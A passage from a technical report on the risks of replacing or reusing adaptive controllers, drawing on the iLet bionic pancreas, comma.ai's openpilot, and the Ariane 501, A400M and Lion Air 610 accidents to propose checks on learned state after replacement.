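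Beta Bionics gives the example of a nervous user who has been announcing ordinary meals as small ones. The iLet gives half the usual dose for a small meal, so it has learned a larger usual dose to compensate. If the user starts announcing meals correctly, the first doses will be about twice what they were. The clinician can tell the user to watch for low glucose until the doses adapt, or can reset the iLet to factory settings, which erases everything it has learned.

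Beta Bionics also warns about a case that is close to an exchange of plants. The iLet uses insulin of a standard strength and cannot detect a stronger kind. If a user loaded insulin of twice the concentration, the same volume would have double the effect, as if *b* had doubled in the earlier examples. Beta Bionics expects an increased risk of low glucose if the iLet is new or reset, and a very high risk, including of severe episodes, if it has already adapted. This is probably because a new iLet starts with cautious doses, whereas an adapted one already gives as much as the user needs.

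### The randomised trial

Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, compared the iLet with standard care for 13 weeks in 326 people aged 6 to 79 at 16 American centres. They randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet. The other 107 kept their existing way of taking insulin and used a continuous glucose sensor. In this second group, 30% were already using a partly automated pump. Beta Bionics supplied the devices and some of the funding.

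The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

| Outcome | iLet, before | iLet, after or during | Standard care, before | Standard care, after or during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 7.9% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Time with glucose at 70–180 mg/dl | 51% | 65% | 51% | 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dl | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

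After adjustment for differences between the groups, HbA1c was half a percentage point lower with the iLet than with standard care, and users spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. Severe hypoglycaemia, when glucose falls so low that the person needs someone else's help, occurred 10 times with the iLet and 3 times with standard care, or 17.7 and 10.8 episodes per 100 person-years. With so few episodes, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out a real increase.

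The iLet group spent less time with high glucose than the other group, although Russell and colleagues recorded 214 episodes of high glucose in the iLet group and only 2 in the other. They attributed nearly all of the 214 to failed infusion sets, the tubes that carry the insulin, and the protocol required reports of such failures only for the iLet group.

Every iLet in the trial started with the participant's body weight and no learned doses, and began dosing at once. The trial is therefore good evidence about installing a learning controller with no learned state, at least over 13 weeks, but weaker evidence about the first few days. Russell and colleagues report that the glucose benefits were apparent within the first four weeks, but a four-week average can hide a few days of poor control. The participants also had training, a telephone call on the first or second day, and staff they could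 contact. In the iLet group, 53 people made 64 unscheduled visits, compared with 12 visits by 9 people in the other group. Someone setting up a replacement at home may have less help, though more experience.

### Results in ordinary use

The iLet has also done well outside trials. Audioboom's *Real-World Impact of iLet Bionic Pancreas, With Steven Russell, MD, PhD* gives results for 3,300 users from the first year of sales. Their average HbA1c was 8.5% at the start, and their later sensor readings corresponded to about 7.3%. Beta Bionics' *Two Year Real World Data*, covering May 2023 to May 2025, reports an average improvement of 1.6 percentage points and a median time below 54 mg/dl of 0.3%, the same as in the trial.

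These improvements are larger than the trial's, but there was no control group. People may switch to a new pump when their glucose is unusually bad, in which case some of them would have improved anyway. The comparison also uses a blood test from before the switch and an estimate from sensor readings after it.

The rule for including users matters more for replacements. Beta Bionics' *iLet Real-World Data Speaks for Itself* counts everyone with an initial HbA1c result and at least two weeks of uploaded data. The company presents this broad rule as a way to avoid a hand-picked sample, but it would exclude a user who stopped using the iLet after a frightening first week. The figures also don't distinguish users on their first iLet from those on a replacement.

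Studies of new users come closer to covering the period just after a controller is replaced. Healio (2025) describes a small study in which adults started the iLet under either a primary care clinic or an endocrinologist. The study recorded no deaths, severe adverse device effects or cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids when the body lacks insulin. Four people in the endocrinologists' group had an infusion set fail. A study this small could easily miss a rare danger, and its participants were new to the iLet rather than replacing one.

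ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The ILet Experience Study* describes a larger, one-year study of the iLet's software in everyday use, without its own control group. The main outcome is the rate of severe hypoglycaemia, and Syfrah (2025) gives June 2027 as the expected completion date. Some participants' pumps will presumably break during the year. If the investigators record when each pump breaks, they could report on the days that follow.

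Researchers have much more data on some other adaptive pumps. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review, cites an analysis of more than 100,000 users of Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, who spent an average of 72% of the time in the target range. For twiist, a newer system with far less data, Close Concerns reports an average of 77% among the first 274 American users. The populations differ, so these averages can't be used to rank the pumps, nor do they show how any of the pumps performs in its first days on a user who has just lost a pump that had adapted to them.

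### Replacing an insulin pump

If an iLet fails under warranty, Beta Bionics sends another, and the user needs a different source of insulin until it arrives. The *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* (2025) gives the same set-up steps for a first iLet and a replacement. The user pairs the glucose sensor, loads insulin, enters a body weight and starts automatic dosing. The replacement therefore appears to start with none of the old unit's adaptation to the user, even after years of use.

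Much of what the old unit learned is still stored online. The iLet sends the user's total daily dose, total basal dose and usual meal doses through a phone app to an account where a clinician can read them and use them to plan injections. But the clinician cannot enter these figures into the new unit, because the iLet accepts no dose settings. The new unit has to learn them again, which Beta Bionics' *Transitioning to the iLet Bionic Pancreas System* says can take a few days, especially for meals.

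This gives every unit a known starting point, as in the earlier control examples. Beta Bionics says the initial doses are conservative for most people, so starting again should usually mean a few days of higher glucose. It also avoids copying unsuitable doses, such as those learned from the nervous user's announcements.

When sensor readings stop, the iLet can keep dosing for a while using baseline doses saved over the previous seven days. A newly started iLet has few saved doses, and Beta Bionics sets stricter limits for its first week. During that week, the iLet prompts the user for a fingerstick glucose reading every hour instead of every four hours, and it stops dosing after 48 hours without the sensor instead of 72. A replacement that starts a new session should go through this stricter week too.

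Users can also check part of the learned state without any equipment. The option to announce a smaller meal appears only after the iLet has adapted its dose for that type of meal at least once. But the option's presence does not show whether the dose is still right, and the other algorithms have no similar sign.

Waiting for the replacement has its own risks, because iLet users have to choose their own insulin doses again. Beta Bionics warns clinicians that users may become less accustomed to doing this, since the pump makes every decision. In its guide, the expected fall in glucose from one unit of insulin is 1,800 divided by the total daily dose. A person who takes 45 units a day would expect a fall of about 40 mg/dl per unit.

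If the person injects long-acting insulin in the meantime, some of it may still be active when the new iLet starts, and the iLet has no record of it. Beta Bionics considers this less of a concern than overlapping doses of fast-acting insulin, because the iLet holds back insulin when glucose is low. The company suggests that a higher glucose target may be appropriate at first for people switching from long-acting injections.

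An iLet can lose its learned state without being replaced. Restarting the device preserves what it has learned, but if someone shuts it down and the battery then drains completely, the user may have to enter a weight and begin a new session. A record that listed only serial numbers would not show that the device had gone back to its initial dosing.

Beta Bionics does not allow people to share an iLet, and warns that sharing could spread infection or cause the device to deliver too much or too little insulin. For example, if an iLet had learned to give an adult 12 units for dinner, and a child who needs 3 borrowed it without resetting it, the first dinner dose would be four times what the child needs. The 24-unit cap would not prevent this, and neither would the sensor, because the iLet calculates meal doses independently of the current glucose level. The basal and correction algorithms could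 only hold back further insulin afterwards.

Other manufacturers rely on users to transfer settings themselves. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Getting Started with Your Replacement Pump* tells users to write down or print their settings. It also warns that the replacement may deliberately have older software, because the latest version requires training. The older version may be the safer choice, since the user is part of the system and knows that version. On an aircraft, a spare with a different software version would be a configuration error unless the operator had authorised it.

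In *Setting up new T-Slim*, a diabetes forum thread, a Tandem user asks for an easy way to copy settings to a new pump of the same model. Others reply that they had to enter each one by hand, and one finds it odd that users can back up the data but not transfer it. The pump maker MiniMed has a process for transferring settings to its Flex replacement pump, but still tells users to write them down first so they can confirm the transfer. A written list works well for values that a person chose, but it works for learned values only if the pump displays them. To preserve the iLet's daily pattern, the user would have to copy 288 baseline doses.

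### A driving computer for other companies' cars

Comma.ai develops openpilot, open-source software that supports more than 250 car models and runs on a separate device that owners add to the car. The company's first planned product, the comma one, was a box for certain Hondas that stuck to the rear-view mirror. According to Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016), the box sent commands over the car's data network to keep the car in its lane and control its speed. A controller can therefore work with a car's connectors and commands even though the manufacturer never tested the two together.

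Openpilot improves more like the fleet learning described earlier than like the iLet. According to *openpilot Documentation*, devices upload driving data by default, and comma.ai uses it to train better models. Each released model is frozen, but the software also makes estimates for the individual car. The code index in *openpilot docs* lists a module called torqued, which estimates how the car responds to steering torque, much as the earlier controllers had to estimate *b*.

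That module sorts its data points into "buckets". Engineers commonly do this so that an estimate does not depend too heavily on one kind of driving. An hour on a straight motorway might supply thousands of points, but nearly all would involve very little steering, so they would reveal little about sharp bends. A controller that stays on a quiet machine has the same problem. A new device would need varied driving before its estimates could be reliable.

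Openpilot has separate safety tests for panda, the component that links the device to the car. The code index includes a shared set of these tests, including some for regenerative braking, and comma.ai also runs tests on physical panda hardware. A check in panda can act as a run-time monitor, rejecting unsafe steering or braking commands. The right limits depend on the car, because a steering command that is mild in a heavy car might be abrupt in a light one.

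Before releases reach drivers, comma.ai can also find faults on ten devices that continuously replay recorded drives. The replays can show whether new software crashes or gives different commands from the old version, but the recorded car cannot respond to those commands. If openpilot steers too strongly for a particular car, the replay will continue along the original path and won't show the car swerving. Testing for that requires the car itself or an accurate model of it.

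The software also has to identify the car. Its code has separate controller parameters for different manufacturers, so a wrong identification can affect more than the learned values. Lightrun's *Subaru Fingerprinting Issues* reproduces a bug report from the owner of a 2017 Subaru Impreza. On 4 April 2022 openpilot recognised the car correctly. The next day it identified it first as "mock", which is not a real model, and then as a 2019 Forester. The owner found that the car had reported the same firmware versions on all three drives.

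One report does not show how common such errors are, but they could undermine an obvious safeguard, in which the device stores the car's model with its learned values and discards the values when the model changes. If the device mistook an Impreza for a Forester, it could discard good values or keep values it had learned on a real Forester. Correct identification would not be enough if the owner moved the device to another Impreza with different tyres or a worn steering rack, because cars of the same model can differ, as the two Franka robot arms did.

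A better safeguard would store the vehicle identification number and reset the values when it changed. This would detect a move to another car but not new tyres on the same one. The software could also compare the stored estimate with the car's first few responses and fall back to a cautious value if they disagreed. The comparison requires some driving, so the driver would have to supervise closely until it was complete.

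### The 2016 order

On 27 October 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to comma.ai with concern that the comma one "would put the safety of your customers and other road users at risk" (The Truth About Cars, *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, 2016). The agency urged the company to delay sales until it could ensure the product was safe, and did not accept the company's own assertions as sufficient evidence.

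The letter came with a special order containing 15 questions, the first about how the device was installed in a vehicle. Electrek reports that the company had until 10 November to answer and faced penalties of up to $21,000 a day if it did not. NHTSA also warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective, according to Fortune (2016). The next day the company's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the comma one. He complained on Twitter that the agency had made threats in its first contact with him.

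People disagreed about whether the agency had gone too far. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argues that NHTSA did not want to shut the company down and was asking for the same assurance of safety it expected from others in the industry. It suggests that having to answer under oath helped scare Hotz off. Robohub points out that many of the agency's concerns would apply equally to Tesla and other carmakers that sell supervised driving systems.

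Both points are fair, but a company that sells an add-on device for other companies' cars has to find out how each model responds, and the carmaker can change a model without notice. Tesla, by contrast, can test its controller on the cars it will control. The first question in the order was therefore a sensible place to start. A full answer would have had to cover how well the controller suited the car, as well as the mounting and wiring.

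The order was about a product that comma.ai abandoned, so it did not settle how to approve a controller of this kind. The company has since released openpilot as open-source software and sells a newer device to run it. This makes responsibility harder to assign, because an owner can install a modified version that comma.ai has never tested. UN Regulation 156 does not solve this problem, because it binds only vehicle manufacturers. In practice, much of the checking of a fitted unit is left to the owner.

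Insulin users also do much of the checking themselves, but they have more information to check against. They enter a weight, which they can verify on any scale, and the iLet asks them to confirm it every three months. They then see the result in a glucose reading every five minutes. A car owner has no comparable number to confirm that the steering estimate is right. The device records camera images, motion, location and messages on the car's network, from which an engineer could work out how closely the car followed the device's commands. Comma.ai also lists "crashes" among the logged data, which probably means software crashes rather than collisions, because the word appears between thermal sensors and operating system logs.

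### Finding the risk just after replacement

A trial's average can look good even if the first few days were dangerous, because those days are a small part of the total. Suppose an iLet user spends 0.3% of the time below 54 mg/dl in normal use, but 2% during the first three days. Over a 13-week trial, those three days would raise the average only from 0.30% to 0.36%, which most readers would take for noise.

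Replacements are rarer than first starts, so they affect the averages even less. Beta Bionics expects an iLet to last about four years. If a user replaces it once in that time and the new unit takes three days to adapt, those days are 0.2% of the four years. Even if severe hypoglycaemia were ten times as likely on those days, the overall rate would rise by less than 2%, from the trial's 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years to about 18.

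The same increase would be easy to detect if the company knew when each replacement took place. At the trial's rate, 1,000 replacements would be followed by about 1.5 severe episodes in total within three days of the new units starting. A tenfold increase in risk would raise that to about 15. A manufacturer with many thousands of users could gather data on 1,000 replacements fairly quickly, without running another trial.

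Analyzing these replacements would require a record of each one. The record should give the old and new serial numbers, the software versions, the time when the new unit took over, and whether it started blank or with learned values. A reset or a drained battery should also count as a replacement, since it too leaves the user with a blank controller. For insulin pumps, the record should include the weight entered and any insulin injected during the gap. Otherwise, the analyst could blame the new unit for an overdose that began with the injected insulin. For driving computers, the record should identify the car and give the steering estimate at the start and end of each early drive.

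The analyst could then compare each person's first week on a replacement with an ordinary week on the old unit. This avoids the problem that people whose pumps break may differ from those whose pumps do not. The ordinary week should come from well before the failure, because a pump that is about to fail may already be controlling glucose badly, which would make the replacement look better than it is. Users who give up in the first few days must also stay in the analysis, because a rule requiring two weeks of data would exclude the people for whom the replacement went worst.

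## Accident reports: replaced units, reused software and missing unit data

Accident reports can show how a replacement goes wrong, because investigators trace a single unit or file back through workshops, software loads and design decisions. Finding out how often this happens would take records of many replacements. Three accidents are relevant: the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the crash of an Airbus A400M near Seville in 2015, and the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018. None of them involved a learning controller, unlike the X-15 crash that Rushby blames on adaptive control. But in each case people relied on an earlier approval or a passed test that was not valid for the machine that flew.

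### Ariane 501: software outside its range

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, as Flight 501. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the results to the main computer. The unit was practically the same as one already flying on Ariane 4, especially in its software.

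Before lift-off, part of that software aligns the unit by working out which way is down and which way is north. It also calculates the horizontal bias, a number that indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The software converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the number became too large to convert, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error.

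The rocket's backup unit had identical hardware and software and sensed the same motion, so it had failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. Engineers had specified the shutdown with random hardware faults in mind, when a healthy backup can take over, but a design error is present in every copy of the unit.

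The calculation that failed served no purpose in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, alignment continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a countdown halted in its last few seconds could restart without a new alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its countdown was different, but the engineers kept it so that the new rocket would share software with the earlier ones. Lions presumes that they saw no reason to change something that worked well. The units failed about ten seconds before the 50-second period was due to end.

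The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could overflow and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the processor had a maximum workload target of 80%, and because they believed these variables were physically limited or had a large margin. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

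A ground test could have exposed the fault if testers had fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified and partly because the test signals would not be precise enough. Lions accepts that their arguments were technically valid, but sees "a definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation.

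A written limit would have been a less expensive safeguard. According to Lions, every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of the restrictions its design imposes. If the unit's documents had stated the largest horizontal bias it could convert, someone could have compared that figure with the new trajectory. The conditional certificates described earlier serve the same purpose.

### A400M: missing data for three engines

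An A400M, a military transport with four propeller engines, crashed near Seville on 9 May 2015 during a test flight before delivery, killing four of the six crew. The Spanish military investigators' report is confidential, so the public account comes from Airbus's statements and from journalists, one of whom saw extracts of the report. The investigators' reports on other accidents can also be hard to obtain. The Spanish defence ministry refused to release one on a fighter crash while a court case was open (Ministerio de Defensa, *Resolución derecho de acceso a la información pública*, 2019).

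The computer that controls each engine needs torque calibration parameters, which are unique to that engine. Torque is the twisting force that turns the propeller. According to Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe*, the computer cannot interpret information from the engine without these parameters. Citing the extracts, Hepher (2017) reports in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* that a failed software installation wiped the data for three engines and that the later upload did not restore the files.

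The cockpit displays gave no sign of the data loss while the aircraft was on the ground. According to a safety document seen by Reuters, the first warning would come when the aircraft was 400 feet up. Regulators had reviewed and accepted this arrangement the year before, because the failure seemed unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks. In October 2014 the engine makers had also warned Airbus and EASA that installation errors could erase the data without alerting technicians before take-off. The investigators concluded that the measures taken in response were insufficient.

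That warning was about human error, but the investigators found that the loss at Seville had a technical cause. This matters for the extra checks, because a check that confirms only that a technician followed the procedure can pass while the data are missing.

Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators* reports that three engines stopped responding normally to the crew after lift-off. When the pilots moved the power levers to idle, the power fell to idle and stayed there. Hepher's sources say that the power had frozen at maximum and that the crew reduced it to stay at 1,500 feet, as controllers had instructed. The designers apparently intended the computers to respond this way to stop a fault in one engine from causing more damage. As on Ariane 5, the designers had not planned for the same fault in several units at once.

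On 19 May Airbus told operators to make one-time checks of their engine control units, according to Engineering News' *A400M crash*. AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015) reports that checks of all delivered aircraft found no similar fault. Buyers were also told not to use the Airbus computer system that had installed the software, and EASA sent them an emergency warning about losing control of two or more engines in this way. Airbus later told Hepher that it had reviewed all its systems to prevent the same chain of causes, but declined to discuss the investigators' findings in detail.

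Airbus and the engine makers disagreed about who should have loaded the software. Airbus workers loaded it with Airbus systems, and the company argued that military rules gave it the authority to do so. The engine makers argued that civil rules applied and that their own staff should have loaded it with their own equipment. An operator that stores learned states would need to decide beforehand who should load them, since the company that loads a state may not know what it should contain.

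Reading the parameters back from each engine's computer before flight was the check needed at Seville. Checking whether the files were present would have been enough to stop this flight, but it would not detect files from the wrong engine. Suppose one engine's torque sensor reads 3% high, another's reads 3% low, and each engine's parameters correct for this. If someone swapped the two files, one computer would overestimate torque by about 6% and the other would underestimate it by the same amount. A technician would have to compare each engine's values with a record for its serial number to catch the swap.

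### Lion Air 610: a replacement sensor with the wrong zero

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The official account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. One of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was wrong by about 21°. Each sensor has a vane that turns with the airflow and two resolvers, which convert the vane's position into electrical signals.

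Warnings about speed and altitude data had appeared on the captain's display since 26 October. Engineers reset equipment and ran self-tests that passed, but the warnings came back. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor. This was reasonable, because the old sensor had a break in its wiring that opened below about 60 °C. The aircraft could detect that intermittent fault, but the replacement sensor had a constant error that the aircraft's built-in test did not report.

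The spare had the correct part number. It had flown on the right side of another airline's 737-900ER, an older model. In 2017 Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, replaced its eroded vane, recalibrated the unit and approved it for service.

KNKT describes tests that showed how this repair could have introduced an error. Xtra Aerospace used a measuring instrument that the sensor's maintenance manual did not list, although an FAA office had accepted it as equivalent. The instrument has a "relative" mode, in which it subtracts a fixed offset from each reading. With the vane at zero, a resolver should give 45°. If the offset is 25°, a technician who adjusts the resolver until the display shows 45° has set it to 70°. The investigators reproduced this error in both resolvers at once, so the two agreed. The sensor then passed the workshop's final tests because the technician measured with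 the same offset.

The installation test could also have revealed the error. Denpasar did not have the recommended test fixture, so the engineer used an alternative that the aircraft's maintenance manual allows. In this test, the engineer moves the vane to its upper stop, centre and lower stop, and reads the angle on a stall-warning computer each time. The reading must be within 5° of the correct value. Boeing and American investigators later tried this method on a sensor with an error of about 33°. The computer showed −31.9° instead of 0° at the centre, 67.6° instead of 100° at the upper stop, and an error message at the lower stop.

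A 21° error is four times the tolerance, so the test should have revealed it. But the engineer in Denpasar did not record the readings. One of the photographs offered as evidence showed a time before the spare had arrived, and others came from a different aircraft. According to FlightGlobal's *Lion 737 Max inquiry uncertain over swapped sensor*, KNKT could not determine whether the test had succeeded.

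The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. A device shook the captain's control column for the whole flight to warn of a stall, and an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Senate Commerce Committee says the pilots almost lost control and made two urgency calls by radio. They stopped the automatic movements by switching off the electric trim, which adjusts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

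After landing, the crew reported disagreements between the two pilots' speed and altitude readings, but not the shaking column or the use of the trim switches. Engineers cleared an air-pressure module and cleaned a connector, and their tests passed. Only the maintenance tasks for a disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors would have fixed the problem, and the alert for that disagreement was not available on this aircraft. The flight had shown that the replacement was wrong, but the people who could have removed it did not get that information.

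The automatic system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had introduced on the 737 MAX. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and lowered the nose when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying manually. During the next morning's take-off roll, the flight recorder showed the left and right sensors 21° apart at 80 knots. Once the flaps were up, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six and a half minutes.

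The captain countered MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute, and the aircraft dived. In later simulator tests, crews could keep control as long as they countered each MCAS activation fully, and the procedure for a runaway stabiliser solved the problem. Those crews knew what to expect, but neither the flight manual nor the accident pilots' training had mentioned MCAS.

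The sensor was one of several causes. KNKT considered the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. The accident archive BAAA reproduces KNKT's list of contributing factors, which includes the reliance on one sensor, the lack of guidance for pilots, the missing alert and the faulty calibration. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019) adds regulatory lapses and false assumptions about how pilots would respond. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, also with wrong angle-of-attack readings, so the danger was not limited to one badly repaired part.

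The sensor's errors could do more harm after it was moved from the older 737-900ER to the MAX. On the 737-900ER, which had no MCAS, a wrong reading could cause false warnings. On the MAX, the same reading could cause MCAS to move the stabiliser. A faulty unit can therefore do more harm in one model than in another, even if its part number is unchanged.

### Inferences for learning controllers

The table compares the failed assumptions. The last column gives the nearest check for a learning controller.

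| Accident | Assumption that failed | Check that would have caught it | Nearest check for a learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | The software would stay within the range of values it had on Ariane 4 | Run the real unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight | Run a frozen copy of the learned state on a model of the new plant |
| A400M | Each engine's computer still had its own data after the software load | Read the data back and compare them with the engine's record | Confirm that the stored state is complete and belongs to this installation |
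| Lion Air 610 | A repaired sensor that had passed the workshop's tests would read correctly | Move the vane to known positions and record the angles | Send known commands after fitting the unit and record the responses |

Some inferences hold whether or not a controller learns. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about the software within Ariane 4's range of velocities, but more of them would not have tested it at Ariane 5's. Likewise, the hours a learned state has run on one plant are evidence only about the range of conditions it met there. Both kinds of controller also need an independent check. If a workshop tunes and tests a controller on the same bench, an error in the bench can affect both steps, as the instrument's offset did in the sensor repair.

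The failure of Ariane's backup is relevant to anyone who copies learned states, because a main controller and a backup loaded with the same state will probably fail in the same conditions. Letting each unit learn separately might help, but both would learn from the same plant and could have the same gaps. A fallback of a different design, such as a simple frozen controller, offers better protection.

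Other comparisons between these accidents and replacing a learning controller are only analogies. In all three accidents, the people doing the check could have known what to check against. A centred vane should read zero, and a 16-bit integer has a fixed maximum. Nobody can look up the right values for a learned state, so an installer has to judge it by how the machine responds. Testing a sensor at three vane positions is enough to find a constant offset, but a learned controller could respond correctly at three airspeeds and badly at a fourth.

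The errors in these accidents also did not change until someone corrected them or the vehicle crashed. A learning controller could fail its installation test and then adapt, or pass and later drift, and the accidents provide no evidence about either case. They also cannot show how often replacement or reuse goes wrong, because the many uneventful cases do not produce accident reports.

Ariane's alignment software comes closest to learning. It estimates errors in the unit's sensors by assuming that the rocket is standing still, so in flight it treats the rocket's motion as sensor error. The Lions report recommends switching it off immediately after lift-off, which resembles the earlier precaution of suspending a controller's learning on a test bench. The comparison is loose, because Ariane 501 failed when a number overflowed, not because the software acted on a bad estimate.

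A remedy for one accident may not suit another. The Lions report also recommends that sensors never stop sending their best estimate, because the shutdown left Ariane 5 without guidance. But Lion Air's faulty sensor kept sending data, and MCAS acted on it. Whether to keep a suspect unit running depends on whether the machine can detect the error and has something else to rely on.

With a learning controller, even a correct replacement part could cause trouble. Suppose a sensor reads 5° high for several months and the controller learns to subtract 5°. A technician then fits a correctly calibrated sensor, which passes the vane test at all three positions. The controller still subtracts 5°, so it now acts on an angle that is 5° too low. The controller's learned state would therefore need a new check after a sensor or actuator is replaced, even if the controller stayed in place.
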